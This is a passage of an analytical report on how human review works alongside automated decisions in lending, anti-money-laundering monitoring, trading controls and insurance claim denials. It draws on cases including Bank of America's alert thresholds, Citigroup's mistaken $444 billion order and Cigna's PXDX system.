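The clearest evidence for human review comes from *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators first made their own decision about each application, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

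In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. Evaluators made worse decisions when they disagreed with it too often. The error formula predicts this, because most possible overrides of an accurate system are mistakes.

Overrides were most useful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. For example, it might count a steady income in an applicant's favour and then list uncertain income as a reason to refuse. Such a contradiction helps the evaluator see which files need a closer look, though it doesn't prove that the recommendation is wrong. The researchers found that differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results.

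Seeing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working with it when evaluators had plenty of information about the applicant, but reduced the benefit when they had little. Perhaps evaluators with little information had nothing to check the reasons against, so the reasons only made the recommendation more convincing. A separate experiment on small loans, which Lu also describes in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, had a similar result. Neither extensive information nor the machine's explanations alone enabled people to improve on its decisions. People who had both reduced the default rate below what the machine achieved by itself, partly by connecting newly available facts with others that had gone unnoticed.

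These evaluators worked in better conditions than many bank staff do. They formed a view before they saw the recommendation, which makes people less likely to defer to it. An officer with 1.7 minutes per file can't decide each case twice, so the same gains are unlikely at that speed.

Officers at the Chinese lender had more time but were less selective. Chen and colleagues found that the officers increased profit on average but reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. The table shows some of the circumstances in which the officers added less value than usual, with each shortfall given as a share of the standard deviation.

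| Circumstance | Shortfall in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| The borrower already had loans from other institutions | 23.8% |
| The officer and the borrower came from the same place | 16.2% |
| The officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | 11.4% |
| The decision fell close to a national holiday | 6.2% |
| The decision fell in the busiest hours of the day | 3.8% |

The lender assigned applications to officers at random, but the officers' hometowns and bad weeks were not randomly assigned, so these findings are correlations. They are consistent with the car-loan results, which also suggested that incentives and complex cases contribute to poor human decisions.

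Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they treat an officer's request for documents that the software had already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion. A careful reviewer might ask for the same documents to check the software's data. Officers who made such requests did add less value, but the link was no longer statistically clear once the researchers accounted for other circumstances.

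In July 2024, the lender, which had judged its officers mainly by how many loans they approved, began giving equal weight to how many of their loans defaulted. Afterwards, information about a borrower's business prospects and family support did more to improve the officers' decisions, and shared hometowns did less harm. But the signs of algorithm aversion and fatigue were associated with larger losses than before. Because bad loans now counted more against them, officers may have become more inclined to trust their own judgement, even where the software's decisions were better. The new policy may not explain all of these differences, because other things at the lender also changed around that time, including the separation of its loan department from the one that brings in applications.

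### More profit for the lender

The extra profit at the Chinese lender is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because its officers offered very different terms from those the software recommended.

| Average terms | Software's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of credit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of the credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

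The officers' credit lines were 27% larger, but their profit was only about 9% higher. Chen and colleagues found that the difference in profit came mainly from the amount lent. Software set to allow larger loans might have produced some of the same gain without officers, although the officers could have helped by identifying which borrowers could safely take on more debt.

The profit under the software's recommendations is an estimate, because the lender did not follow them. The researchers assumed that borrowers with a smaller credit line would have drawn proportionally less and defaulted just as often. They also assumed that if the lender had refused an applicant, it would have lent the money to other borrowers at the average interest rate. They tried several alternative assumptions and say that their conclusions about when officers add value did not change. Those checks support the comparisons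 between kinds of loans better than they support the exact size of the average gain.

The researchers also argue that the missing data on refused applicants do not affect their results, because the software and the officer nearly always agreed in those cases. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much the officers added to profit. But if both wrongly refused an applicant, the review missed the error, and these data can't show how often that happened. The study therefore can't provide the share of errors caught, which the formula requires.

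A profitable loan is not necessarily good for the borrower. The Chinese lender recovers nearly all the money it lends, partly because its collectors may pressure borrowers by contacting their relatives, acquaintances and business partners. Money recovered this way counts towards profit even if the pressure harms the borrower. The officers did help borrowers by charging them lower interest than the software had recommended. Human underwriters also gave car buyers cheaper loans. This helped the buyers who could repay, but more of the buyers with these loans defaulted.

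People may also have a different aim from the one the software was trained to pursue. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the firms that had the slider took on worse credit risks than the other firms, but also gained more orders afterwards. Costello and colleagues suggest that staff at these firms were weighing the risk of late payment against future sales, while the model assessed only payment risk. These overrides were mistakes if judged by credit risk alone, but a sales director might have approved of them.

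### Discriminatory recommendations

Many people expect a human reviewer to prevent unfair treatment, even if the reviewer adds nothing to profit. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for their paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service.

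They first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up numbers. In the other, they received money from a lender and chose how much to send back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how a person they chose had performed, so the bankers earned more if that person had returned more money.

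One group of professionals decided unaided. A second group saw recommendations from a "generic" AI system, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. A third group saw recommendations from a "fair" system that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

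Even so, the professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one. Those who decided unaided favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. The generic system led the professionals to discriminate against women, even though they knew it was biased, and they also discriminated against Italians when using it.

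The researchers nevertheless concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, because they followed neither system very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either system completely. The two findings are compatible because the professionals with an AI system together made about 11,000 choices, and recommendations that sway a small share of them can still change which group comes out ahead.

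The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount whether they had the fair system, the generic one or neither. The reviewers therefore added their own biases without removing the system's. Loan officers can also be biased without any software, and the harm this does to customers should be considered separately.

Choosing between strangers in an online experiment is very different from deciding on a mortgage. The generic system was also more accurate (92% against 85% for the lending task, by the researchers' estimate), so participants whose pay depended on results had a reason to follow it. Banks can face the same conflict when a discriminatory model predicts repayment well. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation.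 EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

A loan officer would also find discrimination harder to spot than these professionals did, because the experiment showed them how much weight the system gave to gender and nationality. An officer who reads one file at a time may see nothing wrong with any single refusal, since the pattern appears only when someone compares many.

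The evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment did make lending fairer in a different sense. According to Lu's interview with Arizona State University, they reduced the number of qualified applicants who were wrongly refused, without a significant rise in risky approvals. But a reviewer could prevent many wrongful refusals and still prevent more of them in one group than in another, so a bank would have to measure both the overall reduction and the difference between groups.

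### Trust in advice from a banker

The second stage of the savings-bank experiment measured how customers responded to the advice. Yang and colleagues recruited customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer could invest €100 of the researchers' money in each of ten loans, and decided once before receiving advice and once after. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from a banker working with AI. A third group got the same advice as the second, but the researchers said it came from a banker and didn't mention the AI.

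The AI and the banker gave identical advice on four of the loans. Customers followed this advice 79.2% of the time when they believed a banker had taken part, and 68.3% of the time when they believed it came from AI alone. The effect was stronger for riskier investments.

There was no significant difference between how much customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI system and how much they followed advice that seemed to come only from a banker. They should have followed the joint advice more if they thought it was better than advice from either alone. A follow-up online experiment also found no evidence that people expected the joint advice to be better. It suggested instead that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable relying on the advice.

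The main comparison involved only 87 customers, and the researchers described the advisers in somewhat different ways. The online experiment used more uniform descriptions and its results were consistent with those from the bank, so the wording is less likely to explain the difference.

Customers benefited from this extra trust because the advice was right about seven of the ten loans. But the bankers had not made the advice measurably more accurate. If it had been bad, the same trust would have led more customers to lose money. A bank can therefore gain customers' confidence by telling them that an adviser took part, even if the adviser approves whatever the software recommends. Giving the adviser the time and information that might make the review useful would cost the bank money, and customers may not notice the difference.

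## What happens when automated monitoring decides which transactions investigators see?

A loan officer can override a refusal because the file is in front of them, but investigators of financial crime see only what the software sends them. This puts a ceiling on what good investigators can achieve:

share of suspicious cases found = share that reaches an investigator × share that investigators recognise

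If automated monitoring sends 60% of suspicious cases to investigators and they recognise 90% of those, the firm finds 54% of all suspicious cases. Even if investigators recognised every suspicious case they saw, the firm would find only 60%.

### How alerts add up to a case

US banks' legal duty to report suspicious transactions is vague. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from illegal activity, that the customer is evading a reporting rule, or that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file the report after detecting the facts. The quoted wording comes from the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America, issued by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN is the part of the US Treasury that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act,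 the main US law against money laundering.

A bank has to turn that duty into numerical rules. Bank of America did so with its own system, Event Processor, which Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) describes. The system scored each alert, grouped the alerts by customer, and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. It generally did not send single alerts to investigators.

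An invented customer shows how much depends on the weights, meaning the points that each kind of alert carries.

| Alert in the past 13 months | Points under light weights | Points under heavier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits just below a reporting limit | 1 | 5 |
| Transfers to a high-risk country | 1 | 5 |
| Payments from unknown third parties | 5 | 5 |
| An unusually large wire transfer | 8 | 8 |
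| Total | 15 | 23 |

An investigator opens this customer's file under the heavier weights but not under the light ones, although the customer's behaviour is identical. The bank could also get the customer investigated by lowering the threshold to 15, but it would then have to investigate everyone else with 15 to 19 points. Changing the threshold alters how far down the list investigators go without changing the order of customers, which depends on the weights.

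Because of the time limit, if points simply add up, a customer who sets off a one-point alert every month will have about 13 points at any time and will never become a case. A weight of zero removes a risk from the score. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that Bank of America gave zero points to some cash-machine alerts for certain exempt customers, and to alerts for structuring, which means splitting up cash to stay below a reporting limit.

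### Bank of America's settings

According to the order, the 20-point threshold was "initially set by stakeholder judgment". It stayed in place until December 2023, although the bank's own tests had shown for years that it was too high.

A bank can test a threshold by having investigators examine groups that scored just below it. If the threshold is sensible, the share of these groups that need a suspicious activity report, called the yield, should be low. At Bank of America it was between 38% and 45%. According to Legal 500, validators also repeatedly warned in their reports that the weights were wrong, with some high-risk factors worth only one point.

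The bank recalibrated the weights in 2021 and, despite those warnings, lowered them overall. It framed the exercise around "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. Some loss is unavoidable under any threshold, and a bank is more honest if it writes down how much it will accept. But for most of the period Bank of America had no objective limit on missed cases, so it had no standard for judging a bad test result.

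In 2023, the bank's head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had produced unfavourable results. The second version concluded that the system was "working as intended". That December the bank lowered the threshold, and a review of past activity then found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 required reports, covering almost $4 billion.

Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, relied on the same system and the same 20 points. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Merrill's own analyses had shown the problem since at least April 2020, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). Merrill paid $7.5 million in June 2026 without admitting or denying the findings.

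In monitoring, unlike in lending, the mistakes a firm notices are mostly false positives. Analysts close harmless alerts every day, and each one looks like wasted work. A customer who launders money without being noticed causes the bank no loss and appears in no report to management. Unless the bank also tests transactions below the alert threshold, all the evidence a manager sees will favour raising the threshold.

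Some activity hardly reached the scoring stage because the system only partly covered deposits of money orders and similar instruments, and the bank did not distinguish money orders from the rest. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car-auction customers received more than 680,000 money orders. Many had consecutive numbers and round amounts, in groups totalling just under $3,000, the level at which identification rules apply. Each of these money orders looks ordinary on its own, so someone has to look for the suspicious sequence.

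For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with a subpoena, a police inquiry or another prompt from outside. Legal 500 suggests that firms treat a high share of such cases as a warning, which is good advice because the share takes little work to calculate. In each case, an outsider had a reason to look at a customer, and the firm can check whether its own system had flagged that customer.

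Crowley and Priamursky take two more figures from an order by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. From 2019 to 2023, the bank did not escalate 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity that its system had captured, so even perfect investigators could have dealt with at most 56% to 82% of it. According to *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), also from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the percentages are instead the share of potentially suspicious activity on which the bank filed no report, partly because the system created no case and partly because there were too few investigators. These interpretations differ because an investigation may end without a report.

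In 2024, the year after the bank lowered its threshold, about 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned. A backlog is to be expected when a bank opens more cases without hiring enough people to read them. The alerts were on record, but until someone opened them they were no more useful than activity below the threshold.

Crowley and Priamursky say that the bank's systems followed fixed rules written by people at the bank, and that it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. People also chose the weights, the threshold and the number of investigators, so machine learning does not explain what happened. A learned model might have ranked customers better than hand-picked points did, but someone would still have had to choose its threshold. A model trained on past investigations would also have had few examples of the customers whom nobody investigated.

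In another example, once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments whose alerts matched the same criteria. This spares customers from having the same innocent payment stopped every month. But if the analyst was wrong, the system also releases every later matching payment without anyone reviewing it.

### About one investigation per person per day

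Bank of America estimated that its new settings would add around 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*. That is about 21 investigations per employee each month, or one per working day. Each investigator would handle more than that, because some of the 750 would presumably manage or train the others. Even so, the bank was planning for hours per case, rather than the minute or two that makes approval a formality in a busy lending department.

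According to Legal 500, the new settings would have doubled the number of investigations, so the bank had apparently been doing about 16,000 a month. It would have needed a second workforce to do the extra investigations its own tests implied were necessary, and it avoided that cost by keeping the old threshold. At an assumed $120,000 per employee, 750 people would cost $90 million a year, or $540 million for the six years from 2018 to 2023. This fits FinCEN's conclusion that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

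No bank can investigate everyone, and the law calls for procedures based on risk. Any workable threshold has to take some account of how many cases people can handle. A bank may therefore decide, with reasons, that groups below a certain score aren't worth investigating. That decision is much harder to defend when two in five of those groups turn out to need a report.

### The orders of 2024 and 2026

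The OCC (2024) had already issued a cease-and-desist order against the bank in December 2024, partly for filing reports late. Vixio's *Latest Payments News* quotes the OCC's finding of "a systemic failure to ensure that its transaction monitoring system had appropriate thresholds" for opening an investigation. The OCC also listed staffing among the bank's unsafe practices. The order required an independent consultant and a review of past activity. It imposed no fine, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024). A bank spokesperson told American Banker that the work done so far "positions us well to implement the requirements of the consent order."

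The regulators disagreed. More than a year later, the bank was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The bank had known about the failure for years, and its compliance staff lacked sufficient skills and training. Hiring 750 people would not have been enough unless the bank also trained them better than its existing staff.

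On 13 October 2026, FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion and the OCC fined it $750 million. FinCEN counts the OCC's penalty towards its own, which leaves $450 million to pay under FinCEN's order, according to MundoNow's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). A separate $11.66 million settlement over apparent sanctions violations brings the total to just over $1.21 billion.

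This time the bank admitted to willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025. In civil cases under that law, "willfully" includes reckless disregard and deliberate blindness, so the admission doesn't mean that anyone at the bank wanted to help criminals or knew that the settings broke the law.

According to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, the bank said that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. "Financial crime compliance is serious, and we are responsible for getting it right," its spokesperson said. In a fuller statement in Proto Thema's *Πρόστιμο μαμούθ $1,2 δισ. στην Bank of America*, the bank said it assigns thousands of employees to fighting financial crime and files hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports each year.

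Going by the last figure, even one year's filings would outnumber the 8,900 missed reports by more than 20 to one. But the missed reports probably differed from the filed ones. They concerned customers whose risks the system had underweighted, and a launderer who has found such a gap can keep using it. The count of missed reports may also rise, because FinCEN's order requires the bank to review past transactions again with a third party, according to NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty*.

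### The same failure at other firms

Regulators have penalised other firms for losing cases at different points between payment and investigator. At UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer, payments never properly entered the monitoring system. FinCEN fined the firm $125 million in August 2026, and the law firm Troutman reports that more than 50,000 foreign currency wires, worth over $10 billion, went unmonitored. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* attributes the penalty largely to changes the firm failed to make after agreeing to an earlier order in 2018.

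CommunityBank of Texas had the opposite problem, because alerts arrived faster than its staff could read them. Kato and Pierson (2021), in *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses*, describe three analysts who each struggled to review about 100 alerts a day, which leaves around four minutes per alert in a seven-hour day. Outside examiners approved the bank's programme during the same five years. An examiner who checked only that each alert had an analyst's name on it would not have noticed that the analysts were overloaded.

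The OCC fined American Express's national bank $350 million in the same month as Bank of America, for late reports and failures to check customers' identities and backgrounds, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026). TD Bank paid the Treasury $1.3 billion in 2024, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*. In its order against TD, reproduced by CapEdge, the OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns in its transaction monitoring program."

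### Customers flagged by mistake

Penalties of this size give banks a reason to flag more customers, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion fine over money laundering failures*, the bank's customers could face more identity checks and closer scrutiny of some transactions.

A mistaken alert usually doesn't harm the customer, because an analyst closes it and the customer never finds out. The harm starts when the firm stops a payment, or freezes or closes an account. A frozen account can leave someone unable to pay the rent or a small business unable to pay its staff, and the firm may act before an investigator has finished, or even started, reviewing the case.

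The customer may then be unable to learn why. American law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, because a warning would help a real criminal. The ban doesn't cover every fact behind the report, but a bank worried about revealing that a report exists will find it safer to give no reason at all. A customer who doesn't know which payment looked wrong can't explain it.

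That explanation matters legally because a payment counts as suspicious for being unusual only if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. If a customer has received $30,000 from a stranger because she sold a car, a copy of the sale contract may be enough to explain the payment. The bank can ask about the payment without mentioning any report, and in many cases it should do so before it freezes anything. Asking would be unwise if the question might lead a launderer to move the money.

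A bank can be right to report a customer who has committed no crime. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* notes that the $5 billion in suspicious activity that Bank of America reported late does not by itself establish that a customer committed a crime. The bank also owed the authorities the 8,900 reports it missed, but some of the customers in them may be innocent. If a bank closes every account it reports, it punishes people on suspicion alone.

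The law doesn't require the bank to close the account. Legal 500 notes that FinCEN said closure is not the only option, and that a bank can instead watch an account more closely or restrict certain products, provided its response matches the risk. But those alternatives take staff time. At the assumed salary of $120,000, a day's investigation costs nearly $500. If an ordinary current account earns the bank $200 a year, closing it after the second alert is cheaper than investigating it properly.

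Banks give more valuable customers a better hearing. In 2022, Bank of America's compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of one of the car-auction customers, after more than 100 money-laundering cases and a failure to understand where its funds came from. Its relationship managers objected that it was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. A customer with a few thousand dollars and one odd payment has no one inside the bank to argue for them, even if their innocent explanation is much stronger.

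The US government is now pressing banks about account closures as well as missed reports. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* cites reports of subpoenas for the names of people allegedly "debanked" (cut off from banking services) and the banks' reasons. Proto Thema mentions executive orders on debanking and a $5 billion lawsuit in which President Trump claims that JPMorgan Chase closed his account for political reasons. Closing an account over politics is a different wrong from closing it because software misread a payment, but a bank that must produce names and reasons will have to keep records that would also reveal mistaken closures.

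FinCEN similarly issued two guidance documents on reporting in September and October 2025, meant to clarify its expectations and reduce the burden on firms, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*. If banks file fewer needless reports, their investigators will have more time for each case they receive, but this won't help with cases that automated monitoring doesn't send them.

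### Moving the threshold

A bank's starting threshold affects how many more innocent customers it must investigate for each extra report. In this invented example, a bank has 10,000 groups of alerts in a month, and 500 of them warrant a report. Its investigators recognise every reportable group they see, and each handles 21 cases a month, the figure in Bank of America's projection.

| Threshold | Cases opened | Reports filed | Reports missed | Harmless customers investigated | Investigators needed |
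|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 300 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 15 |
| 20 points | 700 | 350 | 150 | 350 | 34 |
| 15 points | 1,300 | 430 | 70 | 870 | 62 |
| 10 points | 3,000 | 480 | 20 | 2,520 | 143 |

Lowering the alert threshold from 30 points to 20 adds 400 cases, of which 150 (about 38%) lead to reports. The bank investigates fewer than two more harmless customers for each extra report. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 10 adds 1,700 cases, but only 50 lead to reports. The bank then investigates 33 more harmless customers for each extra report and needs more than twice as many investigators.

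A bank should therefore look at the yield of the next cases it would open, not the average yield of those it already investigates. At 10 points, the average is still 16%, even though the last 1,700 cases yielded only 3%. Bank of America's yields of 38% to 45% just below its threshold put it near the top of this table, where it could have caught many more suspicious customers with a modest burden on innocent ones. People can reasonably disagree about whether to lower the threshold from 15 points to 10, but the bank was far from facing that choice.

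A bank can reduce both errors with the same number of investigators if it finds better weights, which move suspicious customers up the list and harmless ones down. To find those weights, it needs to know what it is missing, so some investigators have to examine groups from well below the threshold, including a few that scored almost nothing. Testing only just below 20 points would never have found the one-point customers or the money orders that the system barely covered.

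The number of innocent people who lose their accounts also depends on how often investigators wrongly recommend closure. Suppose hurried investigators do so for 2% of the harmless customers they look at. That is 7 people a month at a threshold of 20 points, and about 50 at 10 points. A bank can look at many customers without closing many accounts if it requires much stronger evidence for closure than for opening a case. To estimate how many closures were mistakes, it can also have a second team re-examine a sample of closed accounts without telling the team what the first investigator concluded.

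## What happens in trading and insurance claims when approval is only a click?

In trading and insurance, someone with the power to stop a trade or a claim denial can let it through without examining it, because approval takes one click. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past 711 warning messages about a single order. At the health insurer Cigna, doctors allegedly signed claim denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

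The evidence is stronger for the Citigroup case than for the Cigna case. British regulators investigated the Citigroup trade, and the firm settled. Most of the evidence about Cigna comes from journalists who read internal documents and from a lawsuit that is still in progress.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the trade. On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, Citigroup's London-based trading firm received a request to sell a large number of futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. A tool that could have built the list of shares wasn't working, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system.

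The system had one field for an order's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader intended a $58 million order but typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created an order to sell 349 different stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader then checked the size of the order in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

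At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which are limits that a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without reading the list, and chose to override. Another box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

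Software began selling the shares in small slices, which it was meant to spread over the whole day. Citigroup's automatic controls stopped most of the order.

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | – | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248bn | $196bn |
| Orders rejected by the trading software | $7bn | $189bn |
| Orders suspended during trading | $163bn | about $26bn |

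The software had sold about $1.4 billion of the remaining $26 billion when the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, three minutes after noticing an unexpected position on a risk screen. Citigroup lost $48 million. A European share index fell just over 4% in the first five minutes of selling, although the regulators say only that the fall coincided with the trade.

Two teams were supposed to be watching. On the first, the staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave, and the colleagues covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. While the market fell, they called other desks and checked news services to find out why. The second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and it followed up four hours later.

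The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. Both amounts are after a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that the regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, but that the firm had fixed most of the problems its own auditors and compliance staff found in that period.

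### Warnings that people learn to dismiss

Warning fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing many that didn't matter. Suppose a trader gets 20 warnings a day, or 5,000 in a working year, and only one of the 5,000 concerns a serious mistake. A trader who dismisses every warning will be right 4,999 times and save a few seconds each time. If the important warning looks like the others, the trader will dismiss it out of habit.

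Citigroup showed signs of this before 2022. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning about price limits, and the warning turned out to reflect a real fault in the system. The PRA reports that, according to the trader, traders frequently got this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the firm's auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders were right to override soft blocks, so managers were unlikely to notice if traders dismissed every warning.

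The long list also hid what the warnings meant together. In a $58 million order, at most one stock could have exceeded the $50 million level that set off many of the warnings, so hundreds of them at once were strong evidence of a mistake. But the pop-up listed them one by one, and reading them all at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes. A single message about the order's total value would have been much more useful. The system did have a soft block for totals above $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the total "cannot be found".

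Too many warnings can't be the whole explanation, though. Neither regulator found that fatigue caused the mistake, and the trader also approved the last box, which showed a single clear total of $196 billion. After clicking past a long list, a person may treat the next box as one more formality. It would be harder to approve an order out of habit if the trader had to type in the intended value and the system then compared it with the order.

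Ranking alerts by order size would help the people who monitor trades. In May 2018, Citigroup staff were working through unranked alerts one by one and didn't see that an exchange had rejected a large sell order until after its closing auction. The matching purchase had partly gone through, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup's review concluded that the monitoring system should put the largest orders first.

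### Why a hard block works differently

A hard block stops an order even if no one notices or understands a warning. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013 to limit the total value of an order, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The firm never extended the block to its European desk. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the entire order.

The European desk had a hard block of $2 billion, but it applied to each stock separately. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. With 349 stocks, a trader could in theory have sent almost $698 billion to the market without exceeding the limit. Within two weeks of the trade, Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million per stock and added a $4 billion limit for the whole order.

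A hard block stops orders that a client wants if its limit is too low, and misses smaller mistakes if the limit is too high. The new $4 billion limit is about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so a trader who typed $580 million by mistake would still get only a warning. A firm therefore needs hard blocks for orders that nobody could have intended, and a few readable warnings for orders that are only unusual.

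A firm also has to control who can change the limits. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a maximum order size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. Another control suspends trading in a share when its price moves too far. Staff raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistaken trade. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

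### Batches of refusals at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal, and a company doctor signed the refusal. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

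According to the internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, describing 50 refusals in ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, the refusals took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time over the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

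The savings also seem to have depended on doctors not opening the files. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would let it refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Ordinary reviews would have cost more than that.

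One of the refused patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna told him in a letter signed by one of its doctors that the test had not been medically necessary. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, partly because van Terheyden had no previous record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

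Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so patients don't go without care. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse, and he also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

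A list of this kind can be medically sound, and automatic approval helps patients whose claims match it. But a doctor's signature suggests to the patient that a doctor has considered the case.

### What Cigna admits and what the court has decided

Patients filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PXDX, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

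The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). On most points, the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true and decide whether they supported a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish how long any doctor spent on a file. Cigna (2025) then answered the allegations one by one.

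| Question | Patients | Cigna | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Cigna use PXDX to decide claims? | Yes, to refuse them in batches | Admits using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but denies that it is an "algorithm" | No finding about how it works |
| Did doctors refuse claims in 1.2 seconds without opening files? | Yes | Denies it | Undecided |
| Did PXDX lead to the refusals of these six patients' claims? | Yes, for all six | Says three never went through it, and admits that it refused some claims of two others after PXDX review | Three never went through it |

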